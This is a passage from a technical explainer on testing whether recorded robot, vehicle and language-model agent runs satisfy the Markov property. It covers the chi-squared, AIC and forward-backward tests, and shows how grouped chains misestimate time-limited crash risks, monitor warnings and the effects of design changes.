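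*Other agents that learn* can produce both kinds of dependence. As forklift drivers get used to the robot, close encounters slowly become less frequent, which looks like drift. If a driver has a near miss in the morning and keeps away from the robot for the rest of the shift, the afternoon's encounters depend on a particular event. If encounters drop after near misses but not on days without one, their frequency depends on past events as well as the date.

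A trend over time can appear even when nothing in the environment is changing. Allen and colleagues note that the weights within a group can change from step to step even under a fixed policy. Of the warehouse robots that are in Close after the first step, 10% are stuck. The share is 37% after ten steps and about 41% late in long missions, because stuck robots accumulate while passing ones leave. The risk of moving from Close to Crash therefore rises from 1% to about 4% over a mission, which could be mistaken for the effect of overheating brakes.

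Comparing robots with the same recent history separates the two explanations. Among robots that have just entered Close from Clear, the crash risk at the next step is 1% at every point in the mission, so the trend disappears. If overheating brakes were the cause, the trend would remain. In real recordings, each of these comparisons uses only part of the data, so we need a statistical test to decide whether a remaining difference is due to more than chance.

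## Testing recorded runs for dependence on the past

If the robot's grouped states have the Markov property, its next move from Close doesn't depend on how it got there. The simplest test is to sort the recorded moves out of Close by the state the robot was in before Close. The table does this for a log of 110 missions that matches the long-run averages exactly.

| State before Close | Next: Clear | Next: Close | Next: Crash | Total |
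|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 182 | 16 | 2 | 200 |
| Close | 8 | 64 | 8 | 80 |
| Both together | 190 | 80 | 10 | 280 |

A robot that has just entered Close stays there with probability 0.08, and one that was already there stays with probability 0.8. The grouped chain uses 80/280, or 0.29, for both.

The course notes *Inference for Discrete Time Markov Chains* make the same comparison for a sequence of about 100,000 steps between two states, N and R. From N, the sequence moves to R 20% of the time if the state before that was also N, and 40% of the time if it was R. With so much data, chance can't explain a gap that large. In a short log, the rows will differ somewhat even if the process is a Markov chain, so one needs to know how large a difference chance can produce.

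### The chi-squared test and AIC

Write n(h, i) for the number of recorded moves out of state i when the state before was h, and n(h, i, j) for the number of these that went to j. If the state before makes no difference, n(h, i, j) should be close to n(h, i) p̂(i, j), where p̂(i, j) is the ordinary estimate from the grouped chain. The chi-squared statistic adds up the squared differences, each divided by the expected count:

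χ² = Σ (n(h, i, j) − n(h, i) p̂(i, j))² / (n(h, i) p̂(i, j))

For example, the grouped chain predicts that 57 of the 200 robots that have just entered Close will stay, but only 16 do. The table's six cells give χ² = 172. If the Markov property held, a table with two previous states and three next states would give a value above 5.99 only 5% of the time, so the log is clearly inconsistent with the property.

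The likelihood-ratio test compares how probable the log is with and without the extra memory:

G² = 2 Σ n(h, i, j) log( p̂(h, i, j) / p̂(i, j) )

Here p̂(h, i, j) is the estimate for moves from i to j when the state before i was h. For the robot, G² is 179, and the threshold is the same. Anderson and Goodman (1957) derived tests of both types in *Statistical Inference about Markov Chains* and also covered longer memories. A chain is of *order* n if the last n states are enough to predict the next one. *Exact test for Markov order* (2013) describes testing order n against order n + 1 as the classical approach.

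The thresholds are approximations that need a reasonable number of moves in each cell. The log of eleven missions, with a tenth of the counts, gives χ² = 17.2, but this may not be decisive because the expected number of crashes after two steps in Close is only 0.3. An engineer can instead simulate a few thousand sets of eleven missions from the grouped chain, calculate χ² for each, and see how often it exceeds 17.2.

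The *Akaike information criterion* (AIC) compares the models without a significance level. It charges each model 2 points for every free probability and subtracts twice the log-likelihood ℓ. With k for the number of free probabilities, the difference between a second-order and a first-order chain is

ΔAIC = −2(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁) + 2(k₂ − k₁)

A negative ΔAIC favours the second-order chain. The robot's second-order chain has four more free probabilities, two for Clear and two for Close. The Clear row is the same whatever came before, so it adds nothing to G², and ΔAIC is −179 + 8 = −171. With four extra probabilities, selecting by AIC would wrongly favour the second-order chain for about 9% of true first-order chains, compared with 5% for the usual test. The number of probabilities and the penalty both grow quickly with the order.

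### Checking two steps at once

A first-order chain also determines what happens over longer stretches. For two steps, the *Chapman-Kolmogorov equation* gives

P(Xₙ₊₂ = j | Xₙ = i) = Σₖ p(i, k) p(k, j)

The engineer multiplies the table by itself to get two-step probabilities and compares them with the recordings. In the grouped chain, a robot in Close can be there again two steps later by going to Clear and back or by staying in Close for both steps, which has probability 19/28 × 0.10 + 2/7 × 2/7 = 0.149. In the runs, 83 of the 280 recorded steps in Close have another Close two steps later, a share of 0.296 and about twice the predicted 42.

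This check is useful because it tests the kind of result the chain will later be used to calculate. Repeating it over five or ten steps may make a slow dependence easier to see. The recorded two-step stretches overlap, so the ordinary chi-squared threshold doesn't apply. A simple way to estimate the sampling error is to draw missions from the log at random, with replacement, and recalculate the share each time.

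A process can also pass the check for every number of steps without being a Markov chain. Suppose a lamp shows red or green at random at the first two steps. At the third, it shows red if the first two colours matched and green if they didn't. The three steps then repeat with new random colours. Any two of the colours are independent, so the check's predictions are correct for any number of steps. Yet after two matching colours, the next is red two thirds of the time, which can be seen by sorting the moves by previous state.

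*Testing for the Markov Property in Time Series* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2023) traces a test for continuous data, based on the Chapman-Kolmogorov equation, to a 1997 paper by Aït-Sahalia. The test relies on averaging over nearby data points, which works poorly when each observation consists of many numbers.

### Testing for changes over time

Anderson and Goodman also derived tests of whether the transition probabilities stay constant over time. The calculation is the same as before, with the time period in place of the previous state. Suppose 5 of 100 recorded moves out of Close-stuck led to a crash in January, and 15 of 100 in December. If the probability had not changed, one would expect 10 crashes in each month. The statistic is 5.6, above the 5% threshold of 3.84 for a table with two rows and two columns. With the same proportions but only 40 moves in each month (2 crashes and 6),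 the statistic would be 2.2, so a tripling of the risk could go undetected.

The periods can be months, policy versions or stages of a mission. For stages of a mission, the comparison should use steps with the same recent history, because a bad grouping of states can produce a trend by itself. An order test may also reject the Markov assumption if the log mixes nights with days, even though the states are Markov within each period. Running the test separately for each period shows whether differences between periods fully explain the rejection.

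When the condition is unknown, repeated attempts at the same task can reveal it. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* compares the share of tasks on which all k attempts succeed with the kth power of the overall success rate. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on half of its tasks and 50% on the other half has an overall rate of 70%. Two independent attempts at that rate would both succeed 49% of the time, but this agent succeeds twice on 53% of its tasks.

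*Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, 2025) lists several newer tests that check whether a reinforcement learning environment has changed and estimate when the change happened.

### A test for continuous states

Counting doesn't work on continuous states such as raw laser scans. *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2020) presents a test for this case called *Forward-Backward Learning*. Its null hypothesis is that the next observation is independent of all earlier observations and actions, given the present observation and action.

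The test removes what the present explains and checks whether the past and future are still related. One model, the *forward learner*, uses the present to predict a feature of the next observation. Another, the *backward learner*, uses the present to predict a feature of the previous observation and action. The test multiplies the two prediction errors and averages the products over the data. If the process has the Markov property, the average should be close to zero.

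For example, when the grouped robot is in Close, the best forward prediction gives a probability of 2/7 that it will be in Close next, and the best backward prediction gives the same probability that it was in Close before. In the recordings, it was in Close both before and after in 64 of 280 cases, or 0.229, so the average product of the errors is 0.229 − (2/7)² = 0.147. This equals the gap in the two-step check because the Clear row is correct and the whole discrepancy comes from robots that stay in Close.

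The full statistic uses many features and several distances between past and future. For an observation S, a state-action pair X and random vectors μ and ν, it is

Γ(q, μ, ν) = average of {exp(iμ·Sₜ₊q₊₁) − φ(μ | Xₜ₊q)} × {exp(iν·Xₜ₋₁) − ψ(ν | Xₜ)}

Here i is the imaginary unit, φ is the forward learner, ψ is the backward learner and q sets the distance. The exponentials are combinations of sines and cosines that together determine a whole probability distribution, so the test isn't limited to differences in averages. Shi and colleagues used 100 random pairs of vectors and values of q from 0 to 8, and took the largest result, scaled for the amount of data. They set the threshold using simulated normal variables with the same correlations, which accounts for picking the largest of many numbers.

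Machine-learning models always have some bias, and with only a forward learner this bias could be mistaken for dependence on the past. The backward learner corrects for this. With both, the average is zero under the null hypothesis if either learner is right, because the correct learner's errors average to zero whatever the present state is. Shi and colleagues train random forests on some of the runs and calculate the errors on the others, so that memorizing the training data can't make the errors look small.

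The theory requires the agent to choose its actions from the present state alone, a condition that an agent with memory breaks. A test that includes the actions checks the environment, not the policy. A test of an induced chain should leave the actions out, because the policy may also depend on the past.

### Simulated patients, a hidden tiger and real patients

In one simulation, Shi and colleagues generated blood-sugar records for 10 to 20 diabetes patients from a model with a memory of four hours. They tested whether the last k hours were enough to predict the next hour. Over 500 repetitions, the test's false alarm rate was about as intended when k was 4 or more. When k was smaller, the test detected more often that k hours were not enough as the number of patients grew.

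The second simulation was a game in which a tiger is behind one of two doors. The agent listens 20 times, and each time it hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.7. (Shi's later survey gives this probability as 0.85.) Every sound is further evidence about the same tiger, so no fixed number of recent sounds contains all the useful information. Each sound has only a small effect on the prediction of the next. After one sound from the left, the next comes from the left with probability 0.58, and after two in a row, with probability 0.64. With the false-alarm rate set at 10%, the test rejected the Markov property well over half of the time in almost all settings, which used 50 to 200 runs. When the state included the tiger's true position, the rejection rate fell to about 10%.

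Shi and colleagues tested real data from eight weeks of records of six people with type 1 diabetes. Each hour, the observation was average blood sugar, carbohydrates eaten and intensity of exercise, and the action was a dose of insulin. The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. For memories of one to four hours, the p-values were 0, 0, 0.001 and 0.068. Four hours was the first length with a p-value above their threshold of 0.01, so they concluded that the process was of fourth order.

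They then trained a treatment policy for each memory length and estimated its value on held-out patients. Four hours gave the best value, −52.6, compared with −90.8 for one hour. These results strongly support using more than one hour, but give less support for choosing exactly four. The other lengths from two to ten hours scored between −54.9 and −65.1 in no clear order, and three hours did worse than two. With only six patients, differences this small may be due to chance.

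The choice of four also depends on the test. Zhou and colleagues replaced the forests with neural networks that generate possible next and previous observations. They report that the older test raises too many false alarms on ordinary time series. On the diabetes data, Shi gives p-values of 0, 0.010, 0.030 and 0.240 for the new test. At the 5% level, the new test also selects four hours, but at the 1% level used in the 2020 paper it would select three at most. *Assessing Markov Property in Driving Behaviors* (2025) applied the new test to the recorded paths of automated and human-driven vehicles.

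Shi also points out that both tests can miss some forms of dependence. They average the product of errors over all present states. If having been in a state before makes the agent more likely to return to it from one present state and less likely from another, the two effects can cancel.

### Scores on reinforcement learning benchmarks

Researchers can check a method by creating a known violation in a standard benchmark task and seeing whether the method finds it. Mysore (2025), in *Quantifying First-Order Markov Violations in Noisy Reinforcement Learning*, did this for three classic control tasks. His score adds up statistically significant links between observations two or more steps apart, after removing the linear effect of the steps between. The score was close to zero for the unmodified tasks and rose when he hid the angular velocity in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a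 cart, or in Pendulum, where it swings a pendulum upright. Adding independent random noise to the observations lowered the agent's reward but hardly changed the score.

*Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, 2026) introduced a second score that can handle nonlinear tasks. A random forest first predicts the next observation from the present observation and action. A linear model then tries to predict the forest's errors, once from the present alone and once with two earlier steps added. The score is the fraction by which adding the earlier steps reduces the remaining error, so a score of 0 means the earlier steps don't help.

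Mysore added noise that carries over from one step to the next to six tasks, with up to three training algorithms each. The score should have risen as the carry-over became stronger, but it rose in only 7 of the 16 combinations of task and algorithm. It fell in 8 and showed no clear trend in the other. He attributes this to the forest learning the noise pattern itself in simple tasks, which leaves nothing for the second stage to find. A low score is therefore poor evidence that the states are Markov, and he notes that the method has no formal guarantees.

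The method worked well in one practical test. With both velocities hidden in CartPole, its score for a trained policy was 0.42, compared with 0 for the full observation. An ordinary policy earned a reward of 43 out of 500, while one that also received the last two observations earned the full 500.

The score was only 0.002 for a policy that acted at random in the same masked task, and scores for random policies were also near zero in the noise experiments. Mysore takes this as a sign that the method doesn't raise false alarms, but those runs contained the same noise, so a reliable detector should have reacted to it. A dependence that shows clearly in one policy's runs may not show in another's, so a test has to use runs of the policy that will be deployed.

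### TraceToChain

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* describes TraceToChain, a program that does both estimation and testing for language-model agents. It groups steps by features such as the type of tool used and whether an error occurred, and chooses the number of groups that best separates the steps. The estimated chain has two final states, success and failure. The program gives each transition probability a range, typically about 0.11 wide.

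The program accepts the chain only if ΔAIC is positive and the chain passes a *Kolmogorov-Smirnov test* of success times. The test compares the number of steps that successful runs took with the distribution that the chain predicts, and rejects the chain if the largest gap between the two cumulative curves is too big to attribute to chance.

The paper tests this rule on artificial data. The program accepted all 30 sets of 300 runs generated by a first-order chain with five states. Of 15 sets generated by a second-order chain, the success-time test rejected none, while AIC rejected all of them.

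The success-time test's failure is unsurprising, since a chain can correctly predict when successes occur and still be wrong about the steps in between. For the warehouse robot's merged Close state, the predicted and actual curves differ by at most 0.7 percentage points, so the test would need roughly 40,000 successful missions to detect the difference. For the order test, 110 missions were more than enough. The paper also relies on the success-time test to reveal drift, but none of the data sets in this trial contained any.

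AIC did well on the 15 sets, but their memory was strong (ΔAIC between −1,540 and −1,310) and so easy to detect. With five states and two outcomes, a full second-order table has 120 more free probabilities than a first-order one, so AIC rejects the first-order chain only if G² exceeds 240. A test at the 5% level would reject it at about 147. The higher threshold makes false alarms very unlikely, but AIC can also miss a moderate dependence that the 5% test would find.

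The paper's main result is that its predictions agreed with held-out simulated runs for seven agent frameworks, including AutoGPT and ReAct. The authors generated the runs from true Markov chains designed to resemble published summaries of agent failures, then added some noise. For each framework, the program estimated a chain from 200 runs and predicted the share of another 200 that would succeed within a given number of steps. The largest error was 5.3 percentage points, and all seven passed the success-time test. The authors say this doesn't prove that real agent runs are Markov, and that the available recordings lack the step-by-step detail needed to find out.

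The experiment shows that the program can recover a chain when there is one, but the success-time test was lenient even for that purpose. If half of the 200 test runs succeeded, the test would have accepted a gap of up to about 14 percentage points.

### When a grouping passes

A test can detect dependence on the past only if the recordings contain enough relevant moves. Suppose the robot enters a narrow aisle once in 100 missions and leaves it at the next step. Its crash risk there is 10% if it came from the left and 50% if it came from the right. In 1,000 missions with five entries from each side, an exact test at the 5% level would detect this difference only about one time in eight. Crashes often depend on such rare states, so it helps to start extra simulator runs in them before relying on a test that found no dependence.

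A test that compares first-order and second-order chains can also miss a dependence that builds up slowly. In the warehouse where encounter rates differ between night and day, a robot in Clear has an 11.5% chance of meeting an obstacle next if it has just left Close, and a 9.7% chance if it was already in Clear. Detecting this gap reliably would take well over a thousand missions. Counting encounters over the last ten moves, or comparing whole missions, distinguishes night from day much better.

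Running many tests makes a false alarm more likely. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% even if every state is Markov. Dividing the level by the number of tests brings that chance back to just under 5%, but the tests then miss more real violations.

Searching for a grouping that passes has the opposite effect. If a test catches a bad grouping 80% of the time, an engineer who tries ten bad groupings has an 89% chance that at least one will pass, assuming the results are independent. The engineer should therefore choose the grouping on one part of the log and test it on missions not used to choose it. Even then, a pass in the old warehouse is weak evidence that the grouping would pass in a new one with narrower aisles.

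With enough data, however, almost every grouping fails the test. Merging Clear with Close-passing is nearly harmless, but an order test on about 200,000 simulated missions would probably reject that grouping. The p-value depends on the amount of data as well as the strength of the dependence, so an engineer can't use it to judge how far off the computed crash probability is.

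## Working out which results are wrong when the Markov property fails

The Markov property clearly fails in the log of 110 missions, yet the robot's grouped chain still gives the right probability of ever crashing, 1/11. Some results don't depend on the Markov property, so an engineer can still use a flawed chain for them, but their accuracy isn't evidence that the chain's other results are right.

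### Why the eventual crash probability survives

Suppose the log holds N complete runs that all begin in the same state. As before, nᵢ is the number of recorded moves out of state i, and nᵢⱼ the number that went from i to j. Whenever a run is in state j, it either started there or has just moved there. So for every state in which runs don't end,

nⱼ = N × start(j) + Σᵢ nᵢⱼ

where start(j) is 1 for the starting state and 0 for the others. The estimated probability p̂(i, j) is nᵢⱼ/nᵢ, so nᵢⱼ equals nᵢ p̂(i, j). Dividing by N and writing vⱼ = nⱼ/N for the average number of steps a recorded run spends in j gives

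vⱼ = start(j) + Σᵢ vᵢ p̂(i, j)

The expected numbers of visits to each state in the fitted chain, which make up the starting state's row of (I − Q)⁻¹, satisfy the same equations. These equations have only one solution because every state in the log leads to an end in at least one run. The chain therefore reproduces the average numbers of visits in the log exactly. The derivation only counts arrivals and departures, so it holds whatever memory the process has.

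The chain's probability of ever crashing is the number of visits to each state times the estimated chance of crashing from there:

Σᵢ vᵢ p̂(i, Crash) = Σᵢ (nᵢ/N)(nᵢ,crash/nᵢ) = crashes/N

The mean length of a run is the sum of the vᵢ, so it also remains correct. The same is true of the average of any total that adds a fixed amount for each state visited or move made, such as the battery charge used per mission.

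In the log of eleven missions, the agent spends 200 steps in Clear. Of these, 11 start a mission, 170 follow another step in Clear and 19 follow a step in Close. The agent spends 28 steps in Close, of which 20 follow a step in Clear and 8 follow another step in Close. The mean mission length is 228/11, or 20.7 steps, in both the grouped chain and the five-state chain.

The chain therefore always passes a test that compares its crash probability with the observed crash rate. Using new missions doesn't help much. If an engineer estimates the chain from half of the missions and compares its crash probability with the crash rate in the other half, the engineer is comparing the crash rates of the two halves, which differ only by sampling error.

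### What the identity requires

The result depends on how the engineer counts. Recordings cut off after ten steps gave 6.3% for the grouped chain, and smoothing gave 15.7%. The identity also doesn't apply to Dong and colleagues' model, in which a separate chain ends missions at random.

The target must also end the run. In the warehouse where the robot meets more obstacles by day than at night, it meets at least one obstacle in 64% of its missions, but the chain estimated from complete missions gives 66%. The engineer can fix this by cutting every run at its first step in Close and estimating the chain again, which then gives 64%.

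A figure can be correct on average and still mislead. In this warehouse, the chain correctly gives a crash probability of 9.0% over all missions. But 12.3% of day missions end in a crash and only 5.7% of night missions do, so the figure is too low for anyone planning a day shift.

### Three results that fail

For the robot's merged Close state, the table compares the true values, computed from the five-state chain, with those from the grouped chain.

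| Question | True value | Grouped chain |
|---|---|---|
| Crash within two steps of entering Close | 1.8% | 4.6% |
| Ever crash, after three consecutive steps in Close | 54.5% | 13.6% |
| Ever crash, if a redesign forces the robot back to Clear after two steps in Close | 2.0% | 6.7% |

The grouped chain's results are too pessimistic in the first and third rows and far too optimistic in the second, so multiplying them by a safety factor would be a poor way to correct them.

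### Time limits

A robot that has just entered Close is stuck with probability 0.1. If it is stuck, it crashes at the next step with probability 0.1, or stays and crashes one step later with probability 0.8 × 0.1. The true probability of a crash within two steps is therefore 0.1 × 0.18, or 1.8%. In the grouped chain, it is 1/28 + 2/7 × 1/28, or 4.6%, because the crash risk for a robot that has just entered is the average over all steps in Close, and stuck robots account for more than a third of those steps.

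For a whole mission, the probability of a crash within T steps is the starting state's entry in

(I − Qᵀ)(I − Q)⁻¹ R

where Qᵀ is the T-th power of Q, not its transpose. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* uses this formula for the probability that a language-model agent succeeds within a given number of steps. Without Qᵀ, the formula gives the eventual probability, which survives. The error comes in with Qᵀ, because multiplying the table by itself assumes that the same row applies however the agent arrived. As T grows, Qᵀ shrinks towards zero, and the error disappears with it:

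| Step limit | True crash probability | Grouped chain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 2.2% | 3.2% |
| 20 | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| 50 | 8.1% | 8.3% |
| None | 9.1% | 9.1% |

In the chain, crashes happen too early because stuck robots take time to crash. If entering Close were the most dangerous moment and waiting there were safe, crashes in the chain would happen too late, and it would understate the risk of a crash within a short time limit.

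Counting crashes directly avoids the problem, but only for limits no longer than the recorded runs. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* gives the example of a company whose refund agent succeeds on 72% of tasks. The company wants to know how the agent would do with a larger step budget. If the old budget cut off some of the recorded runs, those runs are incomplete, and the identity no longer guarantees that even the eventual success rate is correct.

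### Runtime monitors

A monitor that looks up the risk for the agent's current group doesn't account for how long the agent has been there. When the warehouse robot enters Close, the grouped chain gives it a 13.6% chance of eventually crashing, which is correct because 0.9 × 1/11 + 0.1 × 6/11 is also 13.6%. If the robot is still in Close one step later, it must be stuck, and its risk is 54.5%. The monitor still shows 13.6% for as long as the robot stays in Close, so a monitor set to warn at 20% would never warn.

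The figure is also wrong on average. In Close, 25% of all recorded steps belong to missions that later crash. Long stuck episodes contribute many steps each, and half of them end in a crash.

Monitors therefore need to be checked at the moments when they matter. In 110 missions, the robot reaches a third consecutive step in Close about 13 times. About 7 of these cases end in a crash, whereas the chain predicts fewer than 2. A gap that large is easy to detect, but detecting the difference between 0.7% and 1.5% in the table of step limits would take more than a thousand missions.

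*ProbGuard* has this problem in its example of the unattended stove. According to the paper, the danger grows with the time the agent is away, but the predicates record only whether it has been away for more than ten minutes. An agent that left a moment ago is therefore in the same state as one that has been away for nine minutes. The monitor gives both the same risk, so its warning comes either too early for the first or too late for the second.

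The monitor's countdown for traffic rules solves this for deadlines, but not for other parts of the past. In a left-turn scenario, the estimated collision risk for a car moving at less than 0.5 metres per second is 47% with no pedestrian or other road user with priority ahead, and 57% with a priority vehicle ahead. Neither figure depends on whether the car has just slowed down or been waiting for half a minute. The paper describes these probabilities as well calibrated, but it doesn't compare them with how often collisions followed.

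### Design changes

The recordings contain no runs of a changed design, so the visit-count identity gives no protection here.

Suppose engineers add a mechanism that always returns the robot to Clear after its second step in Close. The robot can then crash only on the move after its first step, with probability 0.1 × 0.1 per encounter. In Clear, the robot finishes with probability 0.05 per step and starts an encounter with probability 0.10. The crash probability per mission is therefore 0.001/(0.05 + 0.001), or 2.0%. In the grouped chain, the crash risk on that first move is 1/28, which gives a crash probability of 6.7% per mission. An engineer who relied on the chain would expect the mechanism to prevent about a quarter of the crashes instead of almost four fifths, and might wrongly reject it.

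A different change produces the opposite error. Suppose a new sensor lets the robot avoid half of the obstacles it would have passed safely, but the robot still gets stuck as often as before. The probability of moving from Clear to Close falls from 0.10 to 0.055. If the engineer updates the Clear row and keeps the Close row, the chain predicts that the crash probability will fall from 9.1% to 5.2%. It actually stays at 9.1%, because the sensor has removed only harmless encounters. This error is the more dangerous of the two, because the company may deploy a robot that is no safer than the old one.

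The grouped chain can also predict the effect of a change exactly. If a wider aisle made both kinds of encounter half as frequent, the true crash probability and the chain's prediction would both be 4.8%, because the share of stuck robots among those entering Close and the course of each encounter would stay the same. Whether to trust such a prediction depends on whether the change affects all the situations in a group equally.

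*Measuring the Unmeasurable* suggests the same kind of calculation for language-model agents. In its example, a fallback tool sends an agent back to planning after a failed tool call. The calculation changes one row of the transition matrix and leaves the planning row as it was. But an agent that returns to planning after a failure probably has a harder task than one planning for the first time. If the states don't distinguish the two, the chain will overstate the tool's benefit. The paper sensibly recommends using the calculation to choose which changes to test in a new benchmark run, not to replace the run.

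### A bound that covers every question with a step limit

One can limit the error for all such questions at once. The *total variation distance* between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences between their entries. Let d now stand for the largest distance, over all histories, between the true distribution of the next state and the chain's row for the present group. Then the true process and the chain differ by at most

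1 − (1 − d)ᵀ

in the probability of any event that depends only on the first T steps.

To see why, suppose we generate a run of the true process and a run of the chain together. While their histories match, we can draw their next states jointly so that they agree with probability at least 1 − d. The runs are then identical for all T steps with probability at least (1 − d)ᵀ. The event can occur in one run but not the other only if the runs differ.

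For the robot, the distances come from the log of 110 missions. The Close row of the grouped chain has probabilities of 0.679 for Clear, 0.286 for Close and 0.036 for Crash. After "Clear, Close", the true probabilities are 0.91, 0.08 and 0.01, which are a distance of 0.231 from that row. After "Close, Close", they are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, a distance of 0.579. So d is 0.579, the larger of the two, and the bound is already 0.82 for two steps. The actual error in the two-step crash probability after entering Close was 2.8 percentage points.

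The bound is loose partly because it assumes the worst history at every step, although the robot spends most of its time in Clear, where the row is correct. Adding up the distances only for the steps the robot is likely to spend in Close bounds the error in the probability of a crash within ten steps at 24 points. Michel and Siegle's method gives 35 points, so the new bound is tighter but still far above the actual error of one point.

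For the nearly harmless grouping that merges Clear with Close-passing, d is about 0.005, so any ten-step probability is within 5 percentage points of the truth. To guarantee an error of at most one percentage point over ten steps, d would have to be about 0.001. Confirming that from recordings is hardly realistic, because by the simple sample-size formula, estimating even one probability to within 0.001 takes almost two million moves, and the engineer would need that many for each history.

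This bound is the best possible from d alone. If a chain gives failure a probability of zero and the true process fails with probability d at every step, the difference after T steps is exactly 1 − (1 − d)ᵀ. The bound approaches 1 as T grows, so it is useless for the probability of ever crashing, even though the chain's value for that probability is exactly right by the visit-count identity.

### Camera errors that last for several frames

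This kind of error is likely in vision systems, because glare or a worn marking that makes a neural network's output wrong in one frame is usually still there in the next. Many published Markov chain models still treat the errors in successive frames as independent.

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* does this for TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that guides aeroplanes along taxiways. TaxiNet estimates the plane's heading and its distance from the centre line from a camera image. The authors replaced the camera and the network with a table of how often each true position leads to each estimate, counted on 11,108 images. For a plane heading to the right, the heading estimate is correct 52% of the time and "straight" 38%. At every step, the chain draws a new estimate from this table, based only on the plane's true position. The paper states that it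 assumes the images are independent samples and their distribution doesn't change over time.

The effect of these assumptions depends on how many misread frames it takes to cause a failure. Suppose the plane keeps heading to the right. If errors are independent, the network misreads the heading as straight three times in a row with probability 5%. If the cause of an error persists, the probability can be as high as 38%. The probability of at least one such error in ten frames is 99% if errors are independent, but 38% if they last throughout. Assuming independence when errors persist therefore understates the risk of failures that need a long series of errors, and overstates the risk of failures that a single error can cause.

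The same paper adds a check that rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong. If an image fails, the system takes another, and it aborts after a set number of failures in a row. In the data, 17.9% of images fail, so if failures are independent, the probability of ten in a row is about 3 in 100 million. The authors take the very small abort probability as a sign that the mechanism works well, but it follows largely from assuming independence. The repeated images are taken moments apart from the same place, so if low sun spoiled the first, it will probably spoil the others. If every repeat gave the same result as the first image, the system would abort whenever the first image failed, which is 17.9% of the time. The paper doesn't compare its predictions with simulated or real taxiing and leaves this to future work.

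Lighting is one measured cause of lasting errors. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, found that TaxiNet classified the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. If half of the missions take place in each condition, the average error rate is 27.4%, and a model with independent errors at that rate gives a 2.1% probability of three wrong headings in a row. The actual probability is 9.8% in the dark and below 0.1% in bright light, which averages to 4.9% across all missions. The model therefore underestimates the probability by more than a factor of two, even if errors are independent within each lighting condition.

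Watson and colleagues therefore estimate a separate chain for each condition and switch chains when the light changes. This removes the error due to lighting, provided someone has identified the relevant conditions. Within each chain, the errors in successive frames are still assumed to be independent given the plane's position, so glare that lasts a few seconds remains a problem.

### A comparison with simulated crashes

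Few published studies compare the predictions of such models with what the full system does. The held-out comparison in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* used artificial runs from true Markov chains, so it could not reveal errors caused by the Markov property failing. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) is a useful exception, which makes the comparison for an emergency braking system in the driving simulator CARLA.

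A car drives towards a parked car, and a neural network decides in each frame whether there is an obstacle. The controller brakes only in frames where the network detects one. The detection rates come from 181,000 images recorded in 500 approaches at 6 metres per second, with a separate detection probability estimated for each range of distances to the obstacle. In 500 subsequent runs of the complete braking system, starting from a distance of 50 metres and a speed of 20 metres per second, the car crashed 330 times. The 95% confidence interval for the crash probability is 62% to 70%.

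The simplest model used one estimated detection probability per bin. It still predicted a range, because the model of the car's movement left some outcomes open, but this range didn't contain the true probability at any bin width. The paper's own model gave each detection probability a range that allowed for limited data and for changes in the detection rate within a bin. Its predicted range contained the true probability at every bin width. A version that allowed only for limited data succeeded with narrow bins and failed with wider ones.

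The study doesn't establish that dependence between frames caused the simple model's failure. It also tested its method with an artificial detector whose chance of finding the obstacle depended only on the distance. The detector's errors were independent by design, but the version that allowed only for limited data still failed with wider bins, because they grouped distances with different detection rates. The artificial detector finds the obstacle 18% of the time at 50 metres and 38% at 40 metres, and a single bin for this stretch has an average of 27%. That is too high for a car entering the bin and too low for one leaving it, so the time already spent in the bin helps to predict the next detection, as it does for the robot in Close.

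In CARLA, several causes could have acted together: limited data, wide bins, the difference in speed between the two sets of runs, and detection errors that persist from frame to frame. Cleaveland and colleagues didn't separate them. One could test for persistent errors in their recorded runs by sorting the images in each narrow distance band by whether the network detected the obstacle in the previous frame, then comparing the detection rates of the two groups.

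Persistent errors would make the estimated detection rates, and therefore the predictions, less certain than they appear. The 500 approaches produced roughly 4,300 images for each five-metre bin, and the usual 95% margin for that many independent images is at most 1.5 percentage points. If all the images from each approach agreed within a bin, the bin would in effect have only 500 observations, and the margin could be as large as 4.4 points.

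Persistent errors would also change the crash probability, in a direction that depends on how much braking the car needs. Suppose there are 20 frames and the network detects the obstacle in each with probability 0.6. If the errors are independent, the car crashes 13% of the time when it needs to brake in at least 10 frames to stop in time, and 75% of the time when it needs at least 14. If the network either detects the obstacle in all frames or misses it in all of them, the car crashes 40% of the time in both cases. About two thirds of the runs in the CARLA study ended in a crash, and persistence could have raised or lowered that figure.

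The success of the authors' own model isn't evidence that the errors were independent. Its theoretical guarantee assumes that the chance of a detection depends only on the car's present state, but the authors describe its predictions in the artificial test as quite conservative, with wide bins. A range that wide can contain the true probability even if an assumption behind it is false.

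## Adding memory to the state to restore the Markov property

The warehouse robot's grouped chain goes wrong because a robot that has just entered Close shares a row with one that has been there for several steps. The simplest repair is to separate them. The engineer renames each Close in the log to Close-later if the line before was also Close, and to Close-first otherwise, and then counts again. The log of 110 missions gives these two rows:

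| From | Clear | Close-later | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close-first | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Close-later | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

This one extra bit makes the chain exact. The robot enters Close only from Clear, and each time it is stuck with probability 0.1, whatever happened earlier in the mission. If it is still in Close on a later step, it must be stuck. The probability of being stuck is therefore fixed in each new state, and so are the probabilities of the next move.

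The probability of a crash within two steps of entering Close is now 0.01 + 0.08 × 0.1 = 0.018, which is the true value. The old chain gave 0.046. From Close-later, the probability s of ever crashing satisfies s = 0.8s + 0.1 × 1/11 + 0.1, so s = 0.545 instead of 0.136.

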